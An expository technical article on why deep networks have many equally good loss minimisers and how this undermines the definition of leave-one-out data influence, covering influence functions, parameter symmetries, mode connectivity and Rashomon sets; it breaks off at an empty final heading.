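# Non-unique loss minimisers in deep networks and the definition of leave-one-out data influence

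## The leave-one-out question and its assumption of a single trained model

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a trained model's behaviour back to its training examples. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging models, curating datasets and paying the data's rights holders among the uses of attribution. The leave-one-out effect, the basic quantity in the field, is the change in a model's behaviour on some input that results from removing one example from the dataset and retraining the model.

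This definition assumes that a dataset determines a single trained model. That is true of many classical statistical models but not of large neural networks, because many different parameter settings fit the same data equally well, and training returns one or another of them depending on choices unrelated to the data.

### Training, seeds and queries

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters, which can be written together as one vector $\theta$. Training adjusts them to a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$. For each example a loss $\ell(z_i, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does with parameters $\theta$; in a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The average is the training loss:

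$$L(\theta; D) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

A setting of the parameters at which this average is as low as it can be is a loss minimiser.

Engineers search for parameters with low loss by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. The procedure starts from an initial setting, usually random, then repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step in the opposite direction. For speed, each step normally uses only a small batch of examples, and the batches come in a shuffled order. A single number, the seed, fixes the random choices of a run, chiefly the initialisation and the data order.

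Attribution starts with a query $q$, the test input whose prediction or loss we want to explain, and a measurement $f(q, \theta)$, most often the loss on $q$.

### The leave-one-out effect

What would the model have done with $q$ if the example $z$ had been absent from training? Write $\theta^*(D)$ for the parameters that training on $D$ produces, and $D \setminus z$ for the dataset without $z$. The leave-one-out effect is then

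$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, q) = f\big(q, \theta^*(D \setminus z)\big) - f\big(q, \theta^*(D)\big),$$

the measurement after training without the example, minus the measurement after training with it. If $f$ is the loss, a positive value means that removing $z$ makes the model worse on the query, so $z$ was helping. Sign conventions vary. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, subtract in the order used here, while Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, subtract the other way round.

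An experiment in Koh and Liang (2017), *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, illustrates the formula. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one coefficient per feature, to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child, but estimated leave-one-out effects did. For a randomly chosen child whom the model got wrong, the four training children each had a score 30 to 40 times as large in magnitude as that of the next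 most influential patient. The score was strongly positive for the child who had not been readmitted and strongly negative for the other three.

These were estimates because the exact effects take a lot of computation. Finding the effect of each of the $n$ examples requires $n+1$ complete trainings, one on the full dataset and one for each deletion (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*).

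### The objective and the training procedure

The expense is a practical matter. A conceptual difficulty lies in the symbol $\theta^*(D)$, which stands for a function: a dataset goes in and one vector of parameters comes out. The usual way to supply this function is to write

$$\theta^*(D) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; D),$$

and recent papers still do. *STRIDE* (2026), for instance, introduces the trained model by this equation and derives the exact leave-one-out effect from it. But "arg min" properly denotes the set of all minimisers. An equals sign between that set and a single vector is legitimate only when the set has one member.

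The training loss is easily confused with the training procedure. The loss is an objective that assigns a value to every setting of the parameters, and any number of settings may tie for the lowest value. The procedure is an algorithm that returns one setting. For example, infinitely many straight lines pass through a single data point with zero loss, but a program that fits a line to that point still returns one slope and one intercept. Which line it returns depends on something in the program, such as its starting values, and not on the data alone.

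For a neural network, such influences include the architecture, the distribution of initial parameters, the optimiser, the number of updates and the policy for ordering the data, all of which *GRASP* (2026) counts as parts of a training recipe. Bae and colleagues write $\theta^*(S)$ for the optimal solution on a dataset $S$ and $\theta^s(S; \lambda, \xi)$ for the parameters that a training run produces, where $\lambda$ collects settings such as the learning rate and $\xi$ the random choices. The parameters from a run need not minimise the loss, since engineers often stop training early.

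The leave-one-out formula therefore assumes that $\lambda$ and $\xi$ can be omitted. Hammoudeh and Lowd remark that the simple definition is "premised on deterministic training", and Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that $\theta^*(D)$ is better understood as a random variable, because a second run on the same dataset will generally give a different model. Accounting for this randomness takes many training runs. To measure the effects of 50 of 1,024 training sequences, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 51 models under each of 50 seeds, one on all the data and 50 that each omitted one of those sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs.

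Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that "influence" has no definite value until one specifies the behaviour measured, the intervention on the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a changed model. The classical definition specifies the first two but represents the training process only by an arg min.

### When the procedure does not matter

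This omission does no harm when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that for some number $\mu > 0$, the loss remains convex after one subtracts $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ from it. Such a loss curves upwards in every direction at least as much as a fixed parabola does. For a smooth loss, this is equivalent to requiring that, at every point, all eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, are at least $\mu$.

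A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimiser. It has at least one because the loss rises without limit in all directions, and it cannot have two because the point halfway between them would have a lower loss than either. Its Hessian also has no zero eigenvalues, so it is invertible everywhere. Many papers assume only strict convexity, which is slightly weaker than what they need. The function $\theta^4$ is strictly convex and has a single minimum at zero, but its second derivative is zero there. The function $e^{-\theta}$ is strictly convex and has no minimum. Koh and Liang therefore also require the Hessian to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) say they assume strict convexity to make the minimiser unique.

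The standard way to obtain strong convexity is $\ell_2$ regularisation, which adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large parameters to a loss that is already convex, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Authors usually include the penalty in the per-example loss, as *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) does, to keep the formulas simple. Logistic regression with this penalty is the most common test case in the field. Li and colleagues use it on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, because the optimum is unique and they can compute reference values accurately.

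In such a problem, every procedure that reaches a minimiser reaches the same one. The final parameters don't depend on the seed, optimiser or batch order, so $\theta^*(D)$ is a function of the dataset and the leave-one-out effect has a single value.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates that number without retraining. The idea is to replace the deletion of an example, which is all or nothing, by a gradual reduction of its weight, and then to ask how fast the minimiser begins to move. Take a weight $t$ away from the example $z$:

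$$\theta(t) = \arg\min_{\theta} \big[ L(\theta; D) - t\, \ell(z, \theta) \big].$$

At $t = 0$ this is the original problem, and at $t = 1/n$ the term for $z$ vanishes. The other terms keep the factor $1/n$, whereas an average over the remaining examples would use $1/(n-1)$, but rescaling a loss does not move its minimum. This setup already assumes uniqueness, since $\theta(t)$ is a function of $t$ only if each reweighted loss has a single minimiser.

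At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $t$

$$\nabla L(\theta(t); D) - t\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta(t)) = 0.$$

This optimality condition holds all along the path, and hence its derivative with respect to $t$ is zero as well. Differentiating and then setting $t = 0$ gives

$$H\, \theta'(0) - \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*) = 0,$$

where $\theta^* = \theta(0)$ is the original minimiser and $H$ the Hessian at that point. This is a system of linear equations for the velocity $\theta'(0)$. Strong convexity does its second piece of work here: because $H$ is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that a smooth path exists near $t = 0$, and the system has exactly one solution,

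$$\theta'(0) = H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

The chain rule carries this movement over to the query, and multiplying by the full weight $1/n$ extrapolates from the first instant of downweighting to complete removal:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(q, \theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

Many authors drop the $1/n$, which does not change the ranking of examples. Koh and Liang increase the weight of $z$, so they get the same expression with a minus sign. Sindlinger and colleagues point out this difference in a footnote.

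Each training example can be pictured as pulling the parameters towards values that lower its own loss. At the minimiser these pulls cancel, and if one example is removed, the parameters move until the remaining pulls balance again. The inverse Hessian converts the missing pull into the distance moved, which is larger in directions where the loss curves little and smaller where it curves a lot. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points.

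For a model with one parameter and loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z_i)^2$, the minimiser is the mean of the data. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3, and removing the 6 lowers it to 2, a true change of −1. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so the approximation gives $-3/4$. The error comes from extrapolating a curve along its tangent, and it shrinks as the dataset grows because each example carries less weight.

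The extrapolation involves uniqueness a third time, less visibly. It estimates the end of the path, $\theta(1/n)$, and one must still identify that point with the model that retraining on $D \setminus z$ would return. If the loss has a single minimiser, the identification is automatic. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the calculus also works on a loss with several minima, where the formula gives the shift of a particular strict local minimum, provided its Hessian is invertible. This extends the method, but nothing in the argument links the shifted minimum to the point where a new run, started from scratch on the reduced dataset, would end.

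### From robust statistics to neural networks

The method is much older than deep learning. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to learn how sensitive it is to small disturbances. Work on deleting single cases from regressions, chiefly by R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg, developed in the same years. The two approaches did not fit together perfectly, and Cook (1986) suspected that the influence curve might hinder more than help as a foundation for diagnostics that reweight cases. The problems were tiny by present standards. For example, one from Cook and Weisberg (1980) had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

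Koh and Liang brought influence functions to neural networks in 2017. Their main advance was computational. A network with millions of parameters has a Hessian with trillions of entries, too large to store, let alone invert. They avoided forming it by using Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They used these products to approximate $H^{-1}\nabla f(q, \theta^*)$ once per query, after which each training example's score is a single inner product.

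Koh and Liang also compared the estimates with retraining. On a regularised logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 handwritten digits, predicted and measured changes in loss agreed closely for the 500 most influential examples. They then tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged and whose Hessian was not positive definite. They added a small multiple of the identity to the Hessian to make it invertible, and found a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This is respectable evidence that the formula retains some meaning outside its assumptions, but weaker evidence about the leave-one-out effect, because they measured the "actual" changes by deleting an example and continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. A run that starts at the old solution is likely to stay near it, and the experiment did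 not test where a fresh run would have gone. Later researchers reported poorer agreement with retraining in deep networks.

Such disagreement may come from how the target is defined, as well as from a crude approximation. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from recent work that one should separate the target from the method used to estimate it. Bae and colleagues note that the leave-one-out formula requires an optimal solution that exists, is unique and can be computed exactly, and that these conditions often fail in neural networks. If $D$ and $D \setminus z$ each have many minimisers, then $f(q, \theta^*(D \setminus z))$ and $f(q, \theta^*(D))$ have no definite values, and the leave-one-out effect of $z$ is undefined until someone specifies which minimisers to compare.

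## Why a large network has many loss minimisers

A dataset's solution set is the set of all its loss minimisers. In a large network this set usually has infinitely many members. Some minimisers have different parameters but give the same output on every input, so it does not matter for data influence which of them training returns. Others give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on queries, so the leave-one-out effect has no definite value.

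### Rearrangements that preserve the function

Take a network with one layer of $h$ hidden units and a single output,

$$F(x; \theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Unit $j$ computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its incoming weights $w_j$ and bias $b_j$, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function $\sigma$. The outgoing weight $a_j$ scales the result before it is added to the output. The order of terms in a sum does not matter, so exchanging all the parameters of two distinct units changes $\theta$ but not $F$. Ten distinct units have $10!$ arrangements, about 3.6 million. The parameters of attention layers in transformers, the architecture behind language models, can also be reordered without changing the function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 such permutations for a layer with only two attention heads of width four.

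Permuted copies are separate points, but rescaling produces a continuous family when $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. Scaling a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this positive-scaling symmetry.

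The smallest case is a network with one unit, $F(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. Under squared loss, every pair with $w > 0$ and $aw = 1$ is a minimiser, for instance $(w, a) = (1, 1)$ or $(2, \tfrac12)$. These pairs form one branch of a hyperbola, and they all compute the same function. Because the loss is constant along this curve, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the tangent direction, which is called a flat direction. A single flat direction makes the Hessian non-invertible, so the derivation of the influence function fails even though rescaling the weights along the curve changes no prediction.

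*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these symmetries component by component. They depend heavily on the activation function. If the S-shaped function tanh replaces ReLU, for example, one can no longer rescale a unit's weights, only flip the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights together.

### Duplicated and idle units

A network with more units than its task requires has additional minimisers. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies ReLU networks trained to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network of $k$ units, with the loss averaged over all Gaussian inputs instead of a finite sample. A student with exactly $k$ units has $k!$ isolated minimisers, all of them reorderings of the teacher's units, and the loss is strongly convex near each one. A student with $k+1$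 units has infinitely many, because it can represent a teacher unit with weights $v$ by two units with weights $\alpha v$ and $(1-\alpha)v$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The strong convexity is also lost, since arbitrarily close to every minimiser at which the loss is differentiable, there are points where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

A unit can also be idle. If its outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the loss. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) showed that duplication and idleness together connect minimisers that would otherwise be isolated. The argument starts from a minimal network, one that could not reach zero loss with any unit removed and whose zero-loss setting is unique up to reordering. Suppose the network gains one idle unit. The new unit's incoming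 weights can move until they equal those of unit 1, without changing the loss. The two units are now duplicates, so the outgoing weight can shift gradually from unit 1 to the new unit while their total stays fixed. Unit 1 is then idle and can replace another unit in the same way. Repeating these moves produces any reordering without raising the loss.

Adding one extra unit to each hidden layer connects all the reorderings into a single set, which Şimşek and colleagues call the expansion manifold. For one hidden layer, this set is a union of flat pieces. There are 12 pieces when a network has three units and two would be enough, and 60 when it has four and three would be enough.

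Every point on the expansion manifold computes the same function. Şimşek and colleagues proved that, for certain smooth activations and data that cover the whole input space, no other zero-loss points exist. Surplus units therefore make minimisers disagree only when the data have gaps. Suppose that a network contains the unit $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 5)$ and that all training inputs lie below 5. The unit outputs zero on every training input, whatever the value of $a$, but adds $3a$ to the network's output at $x = 8$. Zhao and colleagues call a change of parameters a data-dependent symmetry if it preserves the outputs on a particular batch of data but may change them elsewhere.

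### More parameters than constraints

How large is this freedom in general? The standard answer comes from Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Let a network have $p$ parameters and train on $n$ examples with distinct inputs and one number each as target, where $p > n$. Assume squared loss and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. Then the set of parameters with zero loss is generically a smooth manifold of dimension $p - n$, possibly empty. "Generically" means possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. (Cooper writes $n$ for the parameters and $d$ for the data points, so the literature usually gives the dimension as $n - d$.)

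Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, so the error $e_i(\theta) = F(x_i; \theta) - y_i$ must be zero for each $i$. One equation in $p$ unknowns normally defines a surface of dimension $p - 1$, just as one equation in three-dimensional space defines an ordinary surface. Each further equation normally lowers the dimension by one, so $n$ equations leave a surface of dimension $p - n$.

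"Normally" excludes surfaces that touch without crossing or that have corners. Cooper handles these cases by treating the $n$ errors as one map from parameters to $n$ numbers. The set where all errors vanish is smooth and has the expected dimension if the gradients $\nabla e_i$ are linearly independent at each of its points. By Sard's theorem, a standard result of differential topology, for almost every list of error values the gradients are linearly independent wherever the errors take those values. If the list of zeros is an exception, a tiny shift of the targets removes the problem.

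The independence of the gradients also determines the Hessian. For the average squared loss at a point of zero loss,

$$H = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla e_i\, \nabla e_i^{\top},$$

because the terms with second derivatives of $F$ carry a factor $e_i = 0$. With independent gradients this matrix has $n$ positive eigenvalues and $p - n$ zeros, so every direction along the manifold is flat.

A network with 10 inputs, 100 tanh units and one output has 1,000 incoming weights, 100 hidden biases, 100 outgoing weights and one output bias, for a total of 1,201 parameters. With 100 examples, the manifold has dimension 1,201 − 100 = 1,101. If each target consists of $b$ numbers, there are $bn$ equations and the dimension is $p - bn$. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) gives this formula and notes that the manifold may be disconnected.

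Counting gives the dimension of the solution set but does not show that the set has any members, which requires a condition on the architecture. Constantinescu and Popescu (2024), in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks*, prove that a single hidden layer with at least as many units as examples can fit any targets, unless the activation is a polynomial of low degree. They show that some choice of incoming weights and biases makes the $n \times n$ matrix of hidden activations invertible, and solving a linear system then gives the outgoing weights. The tanh network above has 100 units for 100 examples, so its solution set is not empty. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Cooper remarks that practical networks are narrower.

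For tanh networks, the points of this manifold represent different functions, not merely copies of the same network. Zhao and colleagues report a classical result, due to Sussmann in 1992, that under known conditions two tanh networks computing the same function have the same parameters up to reordering and sign flips. Those operations give only finitely many isolated copies, so apart from exceptional points, any movement along the 1,101 dimensions changes the function. Since the training outputs are fixed, the outputs must change on other inputs.

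For the straight line in the previous section to pass through the point (1, 1), its slope and intercept must satisfy one equation, which leaves one free dimension. Among these solutions, the line with slope 0 predicts 1 at $x = 3$, while the line with slope 1 predicts 3. The network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, fitted to the same point, also had a one-dimensional solution set, but all its members were the same function. The dimension of a solution set, or the number of zero eigenvalues, is therefore not enough to determine whether all solutions make the same prediction for a query. Experiments are needed to measure how far predictions differ in practice.

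Trained networks end up at different points in these sets. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, construct zero-loss parameters explicitly, without gradient descent. *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) found in experiments on handwritten digits that training from random starting points can end at parameters significantly different from a constructed minimiser of this kind.

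### Cross-entropy and the missing minimum

Squared loss can reach zero, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, may have no minimiser. Suppose a model with one coefficient $\theta$ has to separate two examples with different labels, at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, and gives the correct label probability $1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$ in both cases. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\theta})$, which is 0.31 at $\theta = 1$, 0.0067 at $\theta = 5$ and 0.000045 at $\theta = 10$. It keeps falling as $\theta$ grows but never reaches zero, so no value of $\theta$ minimises it.

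The same happens in any network with a linear final layer that classifies all its training examples correctly. Doubling that layer's weights and biases doubles the margin between the correct label's score and every other label's score, which lowers the loss on every example. No finite setting minimises the loss, so the arg min in the leave-one-out formula is the empty set. The Hessian in the one-coefficient example is positive everywhere, so it has an inverse, but this grows without limit as training continues and is already about 22,000 at $\theta = 10$.

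Even when the loss has no minimum, it does not determine a unique trained model. Training stops after finitely many steps, at parameters that give each example some small positive loss. Requiring all $n$ losses to keep those values again imposes $n$ equations. By Cooper's argument, the parameter settings that satisfy these equations form a set of dimension $p - n$ for a smooth network and almost all values of the losses.

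### What weight decay changes

The $\ell_2$ penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is also common in deep learning, where it is called weight decay. It restores a minimum for cross-entropy because the penalty eventually outweighs any gain from larger weights. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the one-coefficient classifier has its minimum at $\theta \approx 3.36$.

Weight decay also removes the freedom to rescale ReLU units. The sum $a^2 + w^2$ is smallest on the hyperbola $aw = 1$ at $a = w = 1$. Minimising the squared loss plus the penalty gives the single solution $a = w = \sqrt{1 - \lambda/2}$ for any $\lambda$ below 2. The model then no longer fits its example exactly, but the error is small when $\lambda$ is small.

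Reorderings and rotations still leave the loss unchanged under weight decay, because the penalty does not depend on the order of the units and rotations preserve sums of squares. Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023) proved in *How regularization affects the geometry of loss functions* that, for smooth activations, giving each parameter its own penalty strength leaves only isolated critical points, each with an invertible Hessian, for almost all choices of the strengths. Ordinary weight decay, which uses one strength for all parameters, does not do this for networks without nonlinear activations, but they conjecture that it does for nonlinear feedforward networks with enough data. Even if they are right, there can still be many isolated minimisers.

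A more serious limitation is that weight decay can determine a model's predictions on its training data without determining its prediction on a query. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) analyses ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay and a strictly convex loss. Once the network is wide enough, all optimal parameter settings give the same outputs on the training examples, but there may be a continuum of these settings, and their outputs may differ on other inputs. Among networks that fit the data exactly, the one with the smallest weights is known to be a unique function when the inputs are one-dimensional, the penalty includes the biases, and an unpenalised linear term connects input to output. For each of these conditions, the paper constructs counterexamples showing that uniqueness can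 fail without it.

### Basins and the paths between them

Two runs with different seeds normally end at distant parameter settings. A basin is a region of low loss around a minimiser, and the usual test of whether two trained settings $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ share one is to follow the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues introduced the standard measure in 2020. In the form given in *BUMP* (2026), the interpolation loss barrier is

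$$\max_{0 \le s \le 1} L\big((1-s)\theta_A + s\,\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big).$$

If it is close to zero, the two settings are linearly mode connected. Mode connectivity in general requires only that some path of low loss, possibly curved, joins the two settings.

The examples above show that the barrier between two minimisers is a poor measure of how much their predictions differ. On the hyperbola, the settings $(2, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 2)$ give the same function, and a curve of zero loss connects them. Yet their midpoint $(1.25, 1.25)$ has the product 1.56, so the barrier is $0.56^2 \approx 0.32$. In the other example, any average of two lines through $(1, 1)$ also passes through that point, so the barrier between them is zero, however much their predictions differ at $x = 3$.

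*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that straight low-loss paths typically occur when two models share the early part of their training or have first been aligned using symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found such paths between independently trained GPT-2 language models when the alignment could use rotations and other invertible maps as well as permutations.

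*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) applied the method to much larger models. Alignment lowered the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 between two versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and from 8.10 to 1.53 between a pair of OLMo-7B models. Much of the apparent distance between separate runs therefore comes from how their weights are arranged.

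These numbers probably make the models look more alike than they are. Li and Shen used WikiText, a corpus of encyclopaedia articles, both to learn the alignment and to measure the barrier. A blend one tenth of the way along the aligned path predicted that text better than either original model, which suggests the alignment had partly fitted the corpus. The blends did worse on other tasks. The midpoint of two aligned Pythia-1B models scored 64% on a set of science questions where the original scored 84%. The two Pythia models in each pair had also trained on different versions of the same corpus, one with duplicates removed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed.

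When a barrier remains, it may reflect a difference in how the networks behave. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites work by Juneja and colleagues in which language models that were not linearly connected used different strategies to generalise.

### Does the count apply to language models?

Cooper's theorem requires more parameters than constraints, but language model pretraining has more constraints than parameters. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments), which is 43 tokens per parameter for the 6.9-billion-parameter version. Every token contributes at least one equation, so $p - n$ is negative, and a system with more equations than unknowns generically has no solution.

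Counting equations treats all tokens as equally hard to fit. Repeating the calculation in bits avoids this assumption. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random data, which can only be memorised, and estimated a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate Pythia-6.9B can store 25 billion bits, or 0.08 bits per training token. Li and Shen measured its loss on WikiText at about 3.7 bits per token. If its training text is similarly hard to predict, memorising the information it fails to predict would take about 45 times its capacity.

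Other estimates of capacity are lower, which strengthens the conclusion. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites 2 bits per parameter for models trained on each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit for those trained on it 100 times.

The course of training is consistent with this. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that the loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly early in training because the gradients of different examples come to oppose each other, so reducing the loss on some examples increases it on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise places language modelling in the underparameterised regime, where such interference is unavoidable.

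For pretraining, then, the manifold of exact fits does not explain why there are many minimisers. The symmetries still do, because those of attention do not depend on the data, as *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) points out. Each attention head applies a value matrix followed by an output matrix, and any invertible matrix can be inserted between them together with its inverse. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads of width 128, each with $128^2$ free directions, for a total of 16.8 million. Weight decay would leave only the rotations, which still provide 8.3 million directions. The Hessian of such a model is therefore singular at any minimum, however many tokens it trains on, although none of these directions affects a prediction.

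Separate basins and early stopping can still produce differences that do affect predictions. The Pythia models that Li and Shen compared, from 14 million parameters to 6.9 billion, all had about the same token budget, so that budget rather than convergence determined when training ended. A model that stops above the minimum belongs to the set of parameters whose loss is no higher than its own. This set contains the solution set and has the full dimension $p$, because a small enough step from a minimiser in any direction stays within it. Early stopping therefore allows more parameter settings than exact minimisation would, though their predictions need not differ much.

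In fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, parameters again outnumber equations. Ten thousand answers of 200 tokens each impose two million equations on a model with seven billion parameters. The set of equally good fits then has almost as many dimensions as the model has parameters, and anyone who traces behaviour to fine-tuning data of that size has to deal with this.

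## How far equally good networks disagree

Researchers measure how far equally good networks disagree on a query by training many networks on the same data and comparing their predictions. The statistician Leo Breiman reported an early experiment of this kind in 2001, retraining a small neural network 100 times on three-dimensional data from different random initialisations. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data (Hsu and Calmon, 2022, *Rashomon Capacity*). Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

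### Rashomon sets and measures of disagreement

A Rashomon set contains all models in a class whose performance is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of a reference model, usually the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\theta : E(\theta) \le E(\theta_0) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the reference model and $E$ is a measure of error, which varies between papers. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) uses the error rate on held-out data. Nobody can list every member of this set for a neural network, so researchers train a pool of networks and keep those within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the pool. They call the result an empirical Rashomon set.

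Marx and colleagues call conflicts between such models' predictions "predictive multiplicity". Suppose four networks classify five test images as follows.

| Image (true label) | A | B | C | D | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cat) | dog | dog | cat | cat | 4 of 6 |
| 2 (cat) | cat | cat | dog | cat | 3 of 6 |
| 3 (dog) | dog | dog | dog | cat | 3 of 6 |
| 4 (dog) | dog | dog | dog | dog | 0 of 6 |
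| 5 (cat) | cat | cat | cat | cat | 0 of 6 |

Each network gets four images right, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ambiguity is the share of queries on which at least two models in the set disagree. For $m$ queries,

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some two models label } q_j \text{ differently}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the table it is 3/5, or 60%. Pairwise disagreement on a single query is the share of pairs that give it different labels. With $K$ models, and $\hat{y}_a(q)$ for the label that model $a$ gives,

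$$d(q) = \binom{K}{2}^{-1} \sum_{a<b} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_a(q) \ne \hat{y}_b(q)\big].$$

Its average over the five images is $(4+3+3)/30$, or 33%. Marx and colleagues also define discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that could change if another model in the set replaced the reference model. With A as the reference, discrepancy is 40%, because C and D each differ from A on two of the five images.

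Ambiguity never falls as more models join the set, whereas average pairwise disagreement can rise or fall. In an extreme case from Marx and colleagues, each corner of a square holds 25 points, and diagonally opposite corners share a label. No straight line separates the labels, and each of the four best linear classifiers gets a different corner wrong. Any two of them differ on half the points, but every point receives conflicting predictions from some pair, so ambiguity is 100%.

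Two models cannot disagree on a larger share of queries than the sum of their error rates, because at least one of them is wrong whenever their labels differ. A and C in the table reach this limit, with error rates of 20% each and disagreement on 40% of queries. Marx and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for discrepancy, $2E(\theta_0) + \varepsilon$. They measure multiplicity on the training data, so the bound is zero when the classifiers make no training errors and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is zero.

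Marx and colleagues studied linear classifiers that make training errors, and found that classifiers with similar accuracy can often conflict. On the COMPAS data, which concern criminal defendants and reoffending, one classifier was only 1% less accurate than the best one but disagreed with it about over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of these similarly accurate models was chosen.

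Comparing two networks' predicted labels can exaggerate the difference between them or miss it. Two networks that give "cat" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 disagree on the label, although their outputs are almost the same. Two others that give 0.99 and 0.51 agree on the label, but their losses on an image of a cat are 0.01 and 0.67. This matters for attribution, which usually measures the loss on a query.

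Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon capacity compares the probabilities directly. For a query $x$, let $h(x)$ be the probabilities that a model assigns to the classes, $r$ a distribution over the same classes, and $P$ a weighting of the models in the Rashomon set. Then

$$\text{capacity}(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{P}\, \inf_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(x) \,\|\, r\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, here in bits, measures how far one distribution is from another. The inner step finds the distribution closest on average to the models' outputs, and the outer step chooses the weights that maximise this average distance. The capacity is 1 if all models give the same probabilities, and equals the number of classes if, for every class, some model gives it probability 1. It is 1.0002 for the pair at 0.51 and 0.49, and about 1.21 for the pair at 0.99 and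 0.51.

### Measurements across seeds

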